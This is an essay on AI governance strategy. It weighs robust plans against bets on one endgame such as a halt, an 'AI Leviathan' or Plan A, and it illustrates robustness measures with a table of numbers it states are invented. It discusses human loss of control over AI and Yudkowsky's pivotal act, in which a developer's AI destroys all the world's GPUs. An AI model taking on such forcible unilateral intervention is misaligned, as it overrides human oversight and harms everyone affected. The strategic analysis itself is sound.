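# Robust strategies versus bets on a single AI endgame

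## Endgames, deep uncertainty and the two charges

Planning for advanced AI means deciding what governments, companies and other groups should do about AI systems that may match or exceed human ability at most kinds of work. Many people in the field fear that humans could lose control of such systems, that states could go to war over them, or that a small group could use them to take power. They disagree about how soon the systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make them safe and whether rival states can agree on limits, and about how to plan while those questions remain open.

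Some planners look for a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably by a stated measure in a wide range of possible futures. Others make a single-endgame bet, putting most of their effort into one lasting solution, such as an enforced international stop to AI development, so that success depends on one picture of the world being right.

### Endgames and theories of victory

In this literature, an endgame is a lasting end state in which the extreme risks from AI have become negligible. An enforced global halt to AI development would qualify if it lasted. A safety law that only lowered the yearly risk would not, because even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century.

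*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a 2024 essay by the research group Convergence Analysis, centres on this idea and sets two tests for an endgame. It should be secure, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. It should also leave humanity free to change course later, so that a bad or mediocre future does not become permanent. The security test allows more than a "negligible" risk. If the risk is constant and the average time to failure is 500 years, the chance of failure within the first century is about 18 per cent.

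A theory of victory, a term from military strategy, is an endgame together with a plausible account of how to reach it. Convergence Analysis adds that the account must guide action. If some unforeseen technical barrier stopped AI progress for good, that would be a safe outcome, but nobody can act on the hope that it will happen.

A current example is Plan A, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, summarises it. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human minds. They would use those systems to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably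 pursue the goals people intend for it. They would wait until after that, perhaps until around 2040, to give AI systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear launch and to allow superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The 2024 essay compares three endgames and does not choose between them.

Under a moratorium, states coordinate to prevent anyone from developing AI beyond a set threshold, with no fixed end date. They would need tight control over compute (the chips and data centres used to train AI), and each would be tempted to defect because advanced AI promises military and economic advantage. Humanity could lift the ban once it had adequate safeguards.

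An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency strengthened by AI, with the power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Several parties might create it together, or the first developer might create it alone, much as Bertrand Russell once urged the United States to use its temporary lead in nuclear weapons. Somebody would first have to learn how to control such a system, and a mistake in its design could be permanent.

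Defensive acceleration aims at a world in which AI strengthens defence, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, faster than it strengthens attack. Governments would fund protective technologies and discourage or ban offensive ones. Profit alone gives companies little reason to develop protective technologies first, and people often cannot tell beforehand whether a new technology will favour defence or attack.

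### Scenarios, world models and deep uncertainty

A scenario is one combination of the facts that matter. In one scenario, alignment is hard, AI that transforms the economy arrives within five years, and the United States and China are willing to cooperate. If alignment is easy instead, or the two countries are at war, that is a different scenario. Five facts with three possible values each already give 243 scenarios.

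A world model is the set of beliefs about AI, states and companies on which a plan depends. Plan A's is unusually explicit. Its forecasters believe that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, that a cheating government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent, and that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. Narayanan and Kapoor have a very different world model in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to cause harms like those of earlier technologies, including inequality. A reader who shares that expectation has little reason to want Plan A.

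When such disagreements go deep enough, planners face deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the research institute's methods, defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities of the key variables, and/or how to value the possible outcomes. AI planning plausibly involves all three. People disagree about whether growing capability leads to loss of control, which is a dispute about the model. Those who share a model still give very different odds of disaster. And people who agreed on the odds could disagree about how many years of delayed medical progress a given cut in extinction risk is worth.

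The standard theory of rational choice has difficulty with this condition. It arranges a decision as a table, with the available actions as rows, the possible states of the world as columns and a consequence in each cell. The decision-maker gives every state a probability p(s) and every consequence a utility u(a, s), then picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

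Under deep uncertainty, p and u are in dispute, and often so is the decision table itself. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that even theories that don't require exact probabilities still assume that somebody has already listed the actions and divided up the states. That is a large assumption for AI, because we can't list every row of the table without knowing which enforcement technologies will exist in five years.

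In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes responded by asking how to choose actions today that will be consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They examine a vast range of plausible futures and look for near-term strategies, often adaptive ones, that are robust across them.

Writers disagree about how much AI planners can know. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes it as a premise that "profound uncertainty" surrounds the capabilities of transformative AI, its risks and the best response to them. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if advanced AI is only a few years away, many once-open questions now have answers, including who will govern the United States and China and which companies will build the systems. The post still concludes that no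 single fixed plan can work in every future, because a war over Taiwan or a clash between the US government and a leading AI company would change everything. An advocate of a halt could accept all this and reply that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that this is the one fact that matters and is certain enough to act on.

### Advice with room for both approaches

Convergence Analysis argues that a theory of victory should meet its tests across all plausible scenarios. None of the three endgames it considers can do that alone. For example, a moratorium needs states to cooperate, and a Leviathan needs a solution to the control problem. Convergence Analysis therefore expects a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditionals, such as "if scenario 1 holds, pursue endgame A; if scenario 2 holds, pursue endgame B".

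As long as no theory of victory is clearly preferable, the essay leans towards measures that serve several, since these tend to leave more options later. Its examples are raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. The essay says that if few or no such measures exist, planners might instead "go all in" on one theory of victory or on a small group of compatible ones.

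So the same few paragraphs contain both the case for robustness and the conditions under which a planner may bet. The preference for shared measures applies only to planners without a clear favourite among the theories of victory, so it does not constrain a planner who has one. Planners without a favourite may still bet if shared measures are scarce. The essay leaves open what they should do when shared measures are plentiful but too weak, even combined, to bring about any endgame.

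The essay's reasons for thinking in terms of endgames also favour committing to one. One is that steering towards a single outcome is easier than avoiding many, just as a chess beginner does better to learn one opening arrangement than to memorise every trap. Another is that groups pursuing incompatible endgames without saying so may undo each other's work.

### The two charges

Critics charge that robust strategies are too cautious. A robust strategy has to perform acceptably in very different scenarios, and every decisive measure, such as a halt or a monopoly, does badly in at least one of them. A planner who insists on robustness will therefore drop the decisive measures and keep the uncontroversial ones, which will not be enough in the most dangerous scenarios.

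Searches for common ground give this some support. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, tests policy objectives against nine high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers was desirable under almost all of them. Widening the American lead over China was not, because it looks less valuable to anyone who hopes to preserve an international balance of power. But better cybersecurity is not an endgame. *What makes a good AI safety plan*, a guide from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, says a plan should be sufficient, meaning that the world should end up in a good state if people carry out every action in it. Astral Codex Ten criticises proposals to "regulate a little more" or to react as things come up on the same grounds. Events may move too fast for that, and a regulator who has no picture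 of success does not know what to aim for.

The argument has a gap, though, because a measure that would do harm if a government adopted it today can still belong to a robust strategy if the government adopts it only when certain signs appear. How many decisive measures a robust strategy includes also depends on how the planner measures robustness. "Cautious" is ambiguous too, since it describes Winter and Bullock's position on bans but not on spending. They oppose early bans and want measures that place only negligible burdens on AI companies, but they also want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal authority, so that they can act if the need becomes clear.

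Critics charge that bets on a single endgame are fragile. Each bet depends on a world model made up of many beliefs, and under deep uncertainty nobody can be sure that all of them are true. If one essential belief is false, the bet fails. If the planners have already imposed drastic measures by then, they may leave the world worse off than if they had done nothing.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends and notes that the plan fails if any one of them does not hold. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all eight would hold only about 43 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any plan whose steps must all succeed, although Google's plan is a company's technical programme and not a bet on an endgame. The essay recommends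 adding measures that rest on different conditions, so that if one measure's assumption proves false, another still works.

The charge of doing harm needs its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI out of most hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It favours resilience, which spreads defences across society.

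Neither point shows that betting is a mistake, because whether a plan with a 43 per cent chance of success is worth choosing depends on whether the alternative has an 80 per cent chance or a 10 per cent chance. The critics have to show that a broader strategy would do better. A strategy that only combines many inadequate measures would not do better.

### Three questions that people run together

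People arguing over these charges tend to merge three questions: which endgame is best, how sure a planner must be before committing to it, and who is choosing.

Which endgame is best depends on the scenario. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a bid for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. Cooperation does best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. A bid for advantage becomes more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if international cooperation looks unlikely, but it carries the most inherent risk. A moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least viable of the three. The comparison does not settle which scenario is real, so it does not determine which strategy to pursue. Studying many futures can still lead to a preference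 for one strategy. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, whose plan *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* praises as the broadest published, worked through four possible futures and still favoured building an "off switch" for AI and then halting.

How sure planners must be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. Governments could, at least in principle, lift a moratorium that proved needless, but they might have no way to dismantle a Leviathan, so creating one requires far more confidence. Waiting is also risky. *Foundational Beliefs* uses a forecast that gives a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, by the end of 2029. Winter and Bullock warn that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.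 Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, expect some ideas that look infeasible or unnecessary today to seem urgent in hindsight. Two planners can rank the endgames identically and still disagree about how sure they must be before acting.

The choice of strategy depends on who is choosing, because the same mistake has different consequences for a state, an organisation and a whole field. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than racing for advanced AI or restricting its progress. A state that gets this wrong exposes its whole population to the consequences. A small institute that spends ten years designing inspections for a treaty nobody signs loses that work, but other organisations may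 have prepared for what happened instead. *Foundational Beliefs* accordingly calls for different organisations to concentrate on different strategies, and BlueDot Impact adds that their efforts should complement one another under a common direction.

In a footnote, Convergence Analysis treats a robust theory of victory and a robust portfolio of theories as the same thing and calls the distinction unimportant. But the distinction matters when we ask who is choosing. A single actor following a set of conditionals has to change strategy when the facts become known, whereas the many actors in a portfolio can each keep their own strategy, knowing that most of them are probably preparing for a world that will not come about.

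## How robustness is measured, and why the measure matters

Planners can measure robustness in many ways, and the best strategy by one measure is often not the best by another. Most of the methods come from water management, flood defence and climate policy, where engineers have to size a reservoir or a sea wall for conditions that nobody can forecast. Knowing what analysts in those fields calculate helps in judging whether robust strategies are too cautious.

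### Robust Decision Making

In a conventional decision analysis, analysts first estimate how likely each future is and then work out the best option. Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed around 2000, reverses the order. Analysts start with the strategies under discussion and look for the futures in which each one fails. People who disagree about the odds can still take part, because nobody has to accept anyone else's forecast first.

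*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the procedure with an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

Decision-makers and analysts first state their goals, list the strategies and the uncertainties, and agree on a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, using a simulation in which many different energy users choose technologies and influence one another.

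Next, the analysts run every strategy through a large number of scenarios. The climate study had too many possible combinations of uncertain quantities to test them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The researchers scored each strategy by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best strategy in the same scenario.

The analysts then look for what a strategy's failures have in common. In the climate study, five quantities mattered most, including the damage from climate change and how fast users learn about new technology from one another. The tax alone did well where damage was low and markets spread new technology smoothly. Elsewhere the combination tended to do better.

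Once planners know where a strategy is weak, they revise it and run the test again. Revised strategies are often adaptive: they set out actions to take now, signs to watch for, and further actions to take if those signs appear. The climate study included such rules from the start. Its tax dropped back to the initial level in a recession, and its subsidy ended once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed.

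The last step is to compare trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert mapped which beliefs about climate damage and market failure would favour each policy, and found that the combination was preferable if both problems were at least moderately likely. Probabilities can therefore return at this step, when a planner asks how likely serious damage would have to be to justify the subsidy. The method's developers say that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, but that people still have to decide which strategy is best.

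Making a strategy more robust usually means giving up some performance in particular futures. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three versions of the method on a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. The more weight a version gave to robustness while searching for strategies, the more robust the resulting strategies were, and the worse they did in individual reference scenarios. Adaptive strategies were more robust than fixed ones but did not reduce this trade-off. The criticism that robust strategies are too cautious therefore has some basis, since a robust strategy is rarely the best one for the future that arrives.

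### Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing

Suppose that u(a, s) is the result of strategy a in scenario s, with higher numbers better.

Maximin judges each strategy by its worst result and chooses the strategy whose worst result is best:

choose a to maximise min over s of u(a, s).

Minimax regret starts from the regret of each strategy in each scenario, where b ranges over all the available strategies:

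r(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s).

It then chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimise max over s of r(a, s).

The satisficing measure needs a threshold t for an acceptable result. A strategy's score is the share of scenarios in which it reaches the threshold:

R(a) = (number of scenarios with u(a, s) ≥ t) ÷ (number of scenarios).

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) shows that maximin, minimax regret, satisficing and eight other common measures all follow the same pattern. The analyst chooses whether to work with raw results, regrets, or passes and fails against a threshold, then which scenarios to count, and then how to combine the values into one number. Maximin uses the raw result in each strategy's worst scenario. Minimax regret uses the scenario where the strategy falls furthest behind its rivals. Satisficing counts every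 scenario but ignores how far each result is above or below the threshold.

### A worked example

The table below gives the percentage chance that each of three strategies brings about lasting safety from AI. All the numbers are invented and are not evidence of how real halts or monopolies would perform. The monopoly here belongs to one leading state, unlike the jointly governed international monopoly that some planners propose.

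| Strategy | A: alignment tractable, cooperation feasible | B: alignment tractable, no cooperation | C: alignment very hard, cooperation feasible | D: alignment very hard, no cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 70 | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Monopoly led by one state | 55 | 75 | 10 | 5 |
| Mix of moderate measures | 65 | 50 | 35 | 10 |

The best available scores in the four scenarios are 70, 75, 80 and 15. The halt has no regret except in B, where it scores 55 points less than the monopoly. The largest regret is 70 for the monopoly and 45 for the mix, both in C. The table below shows the resulting measures, with the winner in each column in bold.

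| Strategy | Worst score | Largest regret | Scenarios at 30% or more | Scenarios at 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | **15** | 55 | 2 | **2** |
| Monopoly led by one state | 5 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| Mix of moderate measures | 10 | **45** | **3** | 1 |

Planners facing the same world can choose different strategies depending on how they measure robustness. A planner using maximin chooses the halt, while one using minimax regret chooses the mix. A satisficing planner chooses the mix with a 30 per cent threshold and the halt with a 60 per cent threshold.

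Some of these results depend on small differences. The halt wins by maximin only because it has a 15 per cent chance of success in scenario D and the mix has 10 per cent. If the halt's chance there were 9 per cent, maximin would favour the mix, although both strategies would still almost certainly fail in D and the halt would still be 45 percentage points better in C.

A planner who is willing to name probabilities gets yet another answer. Suppose that alignment is as likely to be tractable as very hard, that cooperation is feasible with probability q, and that the two questions are independent. The expected scores are:

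- Halt: 17.5 + 57.5q
- Monopoly: 40 − 7.5q
- Mix: 30 + 20q

The monopoly is best when q is below about 0.35 and the halt is best above that. No value of q makes the mix best. It comes closest to the lead at the crossover, where it scores 36.9 against 37.4 for the other two. A planner with even odds on alignment would therefore always choose one of the two drastic strategies, although the mix wins by two of the four robustness tests. (With other odds the mix can win. If alignment is certain to be tractable, the mix is best when q lies between about 0.71 and 0.86.)

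The parties can't agree on q, so planners can measure robustness across probabilities instead of scenarios, as RAND's researchers also suggest. If the odds on alignment stay even and q can be anything from 0 to 1, the monopoly is best under maximin, because its expected score never drops below 32.5. The halt is best under minimax regret, because it is never more than 22.5 points behind the leading strategy, while the mix can be 25 behind. When robustness was measured across scenarios, the halt was best under maximin and the mix under minimax regret. The results change because the planner has first averaged over one of the two uncertainties, alignment.

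McPhail and colleagues tested their robustness measures on Adelaide's water supply, the management of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection for a hypothetical Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both put two options in the same order. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98 per cent of pairs of options when the aim was to prevent flooding at Lake Como, but on only 46 per cent for Adelaide's water supply. The choice of measure can change the order of two options only if neither does better in every scenario, as with the halt and the monopoly, which trade places between B and C.

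### The choice of scenarios

The planner has to choose which scenarios go into the table before applying any measure, and omitting just one can change the result from the mix, the most moderate strategy, to either of the drastic ones. If scenario C is left out as too far-fetched, the monopoly's largest regret drops from 70 to 15, and it replaces the mix as the best choice under minimax regret. If B is left out instead, the halt is best in every remaining scenario, so no other strategy ranks above it on any measure.

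The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 4,611 pollution plans for the same lake. It compared three ways of spreading scenarios over the range of possible conditions, using 300 sets of scenarios for each. Changing the scenarios often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 per cent, but the ranking of the plans mostly stayed the same, so a town would usually have chosen the same plan.

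Other studies are less reassuring. McPhail and colleagues themselves describe an airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost when the range was wide. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a study of reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, found that the most robust designs differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) examined two other water systems and found that even the way analysts search for candidate solutions can change the results significantly when the scenarios cover a wide range of conditions.

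The airport case is probably a better guide to planning for AI than the lake study. The lake study's 4,611 options were all schedules for polluting one lake, whereas a halt and a monopoly succeed under nearly opposite conditions. Water engineers can also check their models against decades of rainfall and river flow, but there have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI against which to check a model.

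Some analysts hope to avoid the problem by covering every plausible condition without assigning likelihoods. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compared several ways of generating scenarios for the same water system, including one meant to be neutral, and found that they ranked water users' robustness differently. According to the study's preprint, a "neutral" analysis still assumes something about how far each uncertain factor can range and whether the factors vary independently. The AI table also depends on such assumptions. If very hard alignment frightens governments into cooperating, for example, there is little reason to give scenario D its own column.

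### Does counting scenarios bring probabilities back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper worry, which is that robustness may depend on the very probabilities it was supposed to do without.

Suppose the planner splits scenario B in the table into three, because states might refuse to cooperate because of distrust, war or ineffective inspections. Each new scenario keeps B's scores. The world hasn't changed, but at a 60 per cent threshold the monopoly now passes three scenarios and the halt two, so the monopoly wins. Counting scenarios amounts to treating them as equally likely and maximising the probability of a pass. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed an influential robustness criterion in 1972, acknowledged this equivalence. Maximin and minimax regret avoid the problem because they depend only on extreme values, which extra copies of a scenario don't change.

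Counting probability estimates instead of scenarios does not obviously help. The intuitive case for robustness is that a policy which is best on the planner's favourite estimate may be disastrous on others that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad find this persuasive and also use it against maximin-style rules, under which the choice can depend entirely on one or two extreme estimates. But the objection has force only if most of the reasonable estimates count against the policy, and "most" requires some way of weighing sets of estimates against one another. If those weights are themselves probabilities, the estimates collapse into a single one, as the statistician Leonard Savage argued. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that the chance of cooperation is 0.2, and 50 per cent confident that it is 0.6, has in effect put it at 0.4 and could simply maximise expected value using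 that figure.

They reply that such weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the estimates is correct. Many philosophers who work with imprecise probabilities deny that exactly one is. In these philosophers' view, an opinion should be vague when the evidence is vague, and the whole set of estimates represents that opinion. The weights then describe how widely a policy is supported across the set, not how likely any estimate is to be true.

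Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this reply will convince everyone. They notice that researchers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct figure to be known. The reply also doesn't help a planner who counts scenarios, as most robustness analyses do, because exactly one scenario will come true. Mogensen and Thorstad say that the charge of bringing probabilities in "via the back door" is harder to evade there.

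I would not conclude from this that counting scenarios is useless.

A planner who counts scenarios should be ready to defend weighting them equally, just as a forecaster has to defend a probability.

### Why settle for good enough?

The other challenge concerns satisficing, which here means counting the cases in which a strategy meets a threshold for being good enough. Robustness doesn't require this, so Mogensen and Thorstad ask what could justify it. A planner just as concerned with robustness could instead count the cases in which a strategy is the *best* one available. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s, applied to probability estimates. In the four scenarios in the table, such a rule would favour the halt, which is best in A, C and D.

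Their answer comes from voting theory. They treat each probability estimate as a voter and each strategy as a candidate. Starr's rule is then plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, and satisficing is approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable.

Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In one example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, so the mixture wins. If a second mixture with a more generous subsidy is added, the 60 per cent divide evenly between the two mixtures, and the tax wins with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, most supporters of one mixture would also approve of the other, and the tax would still lose. This matters for policy because anyone can divide a strategy into as many variants as they like. An AI planner should not get a different answer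 just because they listed five designs for a halt and one for a monopoly.

The argument works only if the threshold is fixed. Regret depends on which strategies are on the list. In the table, removing the monopoly, which minimax regret ranked last, leaves the mix's 50 as the best score in B. The halt's largest regret then falls from 55 to 30 while the mix's stays at 45, so minimax regret now ranks the halt above the mix. The mix still does better under a fixed 30 per cent threshold.

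Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret measures that RAND's researchers normally use. Lempert and colleagues had defended these measures by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than consistency when the list of options changes. They add that catastrophes are bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

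Scenario D illustrates the last point. The mix fails there nine times out of ten, but its regret is only 5 points because none of the three strategies does much better. It seems fair to give D little weight when choosing among the three. But the low regret also hides a sign that the list is missing a strategy, and finding such gaps is much of the reason for running a stress test.

The voting argument has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It shows only that approval voting has an advantage over plurality voting, but there are many other voting systems, some of which use no threshold. Satisficing also discards information, since a 29 per cent chance of safety counts the same as no chance. The authors suggest treating a robustly satisfactory result as a necessary condition and using other criteria to choose among the strategies that meet it.

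### Robustness as a working method for institutions

A sceptic could ask why planners don't make their best guesses and maximise expected value, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy.

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad replies by distinguishing what makes a decision right from how people should make it. Even if the right action is always the one with the highest expected value, people shouldn't necessarily calculate expected values. Someone who calculated before every kindness to their family would probably be a worse parent or partner than someone who acted out of love. Similarly, an institution may make better decisions by stress-testing its plans than by trying to assign a probability to everything.

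He gives practical reasons to think so. A full probabilistic model of a deeply uncertain problem costs more than most institutions can afford, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they can't make it reliable. Complicated models can also do worse than simple ones when data are sparse, because they fit the noise. London's planners faced this kind of problem when deciding how high to build the Thames flood defences for the next hundred years, because climate models could not reliably predict local conditions. They supplemented traditional analysis with methods designed for deep uncertainty.

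Thorstad uses the same distinction to answer critics who say that these methods only repackage old rules such as maximin. Those rules apply at the final choice, when the options and scenarios are already set. Most of the work in Robust Decision Making comes earlier, in building the model, finding new options and deciding when to stop.

A rule of thumb still needs evidence that it works. Mogensen and Thorstad had pointed out that robust methods are too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of the policies they produced, and that general knowledge about good decision-making is little help in predicting results over such periods. The problem is worse for AI endgames because the world may get only one attempt at a halt or a monopoly, whereas a water authority can learn from one reservoir to the next. The procedure, which exposes hidden assumptions and produces new options, is therefore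 much easier to defend than whichever formula the planner applies at the end.

### Robust strategies can be drastic

The threshold is the main factor in whether a satisficing planner chooses moderate measures. In the invented table, the mix wins outright only when the threshold is above 20 per cent and no higher than 35. Between 35 and 50 per cent all three strategies tie, with two passes each. The halt wins outright at 60 per cent, and also at 12 per cent, where it is the only strategy to pass in all four scenarios.

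McPhail and colleagues associate a high threshold with strong aversion to risk, but here it has the opposite effect. A planner who regards anything below 60 per cent as failure values the mix's 50 per cent in scenario B no more than the halt's 20, and so has no reason to give up the halt's high scores elsewhere to secure it. Raising the threshold can therefore make it more attractive to gamble on a strategy that only sometimes meets it. Maximin, usually considered the most pessimistic rule, also favours the halt, so a robust strategy is not necessarily a cautious one.

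They advise water managers to use a threshold where there is a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water, and regret where the main worry is paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. People who plan for AI disagree about which of these situations they are in. Someone who thinks a 50 per cent chance of lasting safety is intolerable has a hard requirement and would use a high threshold. Someone who mainly fears imposing a needless halt would use regret, but would need a table that includes the costs of a halt. This table leaves out both those costs and the value of waiting for more information.

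Critics who say that robust planning leads to timid strategies therefore can't rely on the definition of robustness. They have to show that planners in practice choose measures, thresholds and scenarios that favour moderate options. They should look for evidence of this in the few robustness exercises that have actually been done on AI policy.

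## What makes a strategy a bold bet

If a robust strategy can be drastic, critics of bold bets need to say which feature of those bets they object to. "Bold" can refer to at least four properties, and a strategy can have some without the others.

- Size is how much the strategy changes: how many states, companies and people have to act differently, and at what cost.
- Irreversibility is how hard it would be to get back to the starting point if the strategy turned out to be a mistake.
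- Concentration is the share of a planner's effort that goes into one endgame.
- Dependence on one world model is how much of that model has to be true for the strategy to work.

A single-endgame bet is high on concentration and dependence by definition. It doesn't have to be large or irreversible.

### How the properties come apart

A global halt is about as large as a policy can be, since it stops an industry's main activity in every country. Governments could still lift it, and how easily depends on the design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that lets existing AI chips keep running under inspection, so development could restart quickly. It also discusses scrapping the chips and their supply chain, which would halt the same activity, but a country might then need a decade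 or more to rebuild. Even an easily lifted halt could do some permanent harm, because people may die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

A single researcher can do something irreversible in an afternoon by publishing a much more efficient way to train AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says governments can destroy a data centre but can't really uninvent an algorithm (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours podcast interview, July 2026).

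How concentrated a bet is depends on who makes it as well as on the plan. A small institute that works only on inspections for a halt has put everything into one endgame, but it costs little to run and can change direction next year. A government could join the same halt and still spend most of its AI safety budget on cybersecurity and pandemic defences.

Strategies that look moderate can also depend heavily on one set of assumptions about the world. Kokotajlo's team describes a "Plan C", in which the United States imposes modest safety rules and gives up part of its lead over China as a result. The rules can't slow American companies by more than a few months, or China would overtake them. The plan therefore works only if a few months are enough to make the systems safe. Kokotajlo thinks that solving alignment will probably take more than a year.

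A large measure can appeal to people with different world models. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to halt AI development mainly because they fear that AI will escape human control, but they say it would also help to prevent mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems. Someone who doubts that AI will escape control could therefore support the treaty too. Whether they expect it to work would still depend on their beliefs about chips, inspections and rival states.

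### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of bet that very few people could carry out, which he calls a pivotal act. The word "pivotal" originally covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including human extinction. A pivotal act is now defined as an action that makes a large positive difference on that timescale. People often use the term more narrowly, for a single deliberate action that ends the period of acute danger from AI. In the standard example, a developer orders its AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, so that nobody else can build a dangerous AI.

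The revised definition is meant to exclude events that are merely important. Legal research on who pays when a factory robot injures a worker is useful, and someone could argue that it slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe, but it would leave the world in much the same danger. Even an event that raised humanity's chances from 50 to 51 per cent would not be pivotal. If "pivotal" covered everything that might help, researchers could choose problems they were sure they could finish and still claim to be working on the decisive ones.

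Yudkowsky argues that no "weak" pivotal act exists, because an AI too limited to be dangerous is also too limited to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If people could stop them without advanced AI, they would not need to wait for it. A pivotal act therefore needs a powerful system that its developer can already control, so the plan depends heavily on one world model. One developer has to solve enough of alignment to trust its system with a forcible worldwide intervention, and has to do so before anyone else builds an unsafe system.

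Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepts much of this reasoning in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. He denies that the first developer with a safe system should therefore shut down the others by force. He thinks it could instead show influential outsiders who had doubted the danger what its AI can do, and help them regulate AI.

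Critch also thinks the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. Other developers would learn of it, for instance from departing staff, and would race harder and take more risks. The company would have to recruit people willing to attack outsiders, and those people might come to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could react. Critch wants humanity to have equipment that can disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

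Critch's alternative, set out in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about a decisive change piece by piece. In his example, states and companies make the internet much more secure and install devices that can emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down machines that seem to be running rogue AI. Different groups would design, build and install these devices.

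Yudkowsky replied under the post that this was less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Another commenter asked what a system based in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. These are good objections to the example. Spreading the work across many institutions makes it less likely that one group's error decides everything, but the system could still be as large and as hard to remove as anything a single developer would impose.

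Researchers also disagree about whether success requires a pivotal act. Sceptics compare AI with a nuclear power station, which is safe mainly because engineers have added many layers of protection, and only occasionally because somebody acts heroically. They also expect commercial pressure to help, since an AI that does what its users want is a better product. Defenders answer that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to recognise an exception to it. They argue that advanced AI has no close precedent and will lead to disaster unless somebody deliberately prevents it.

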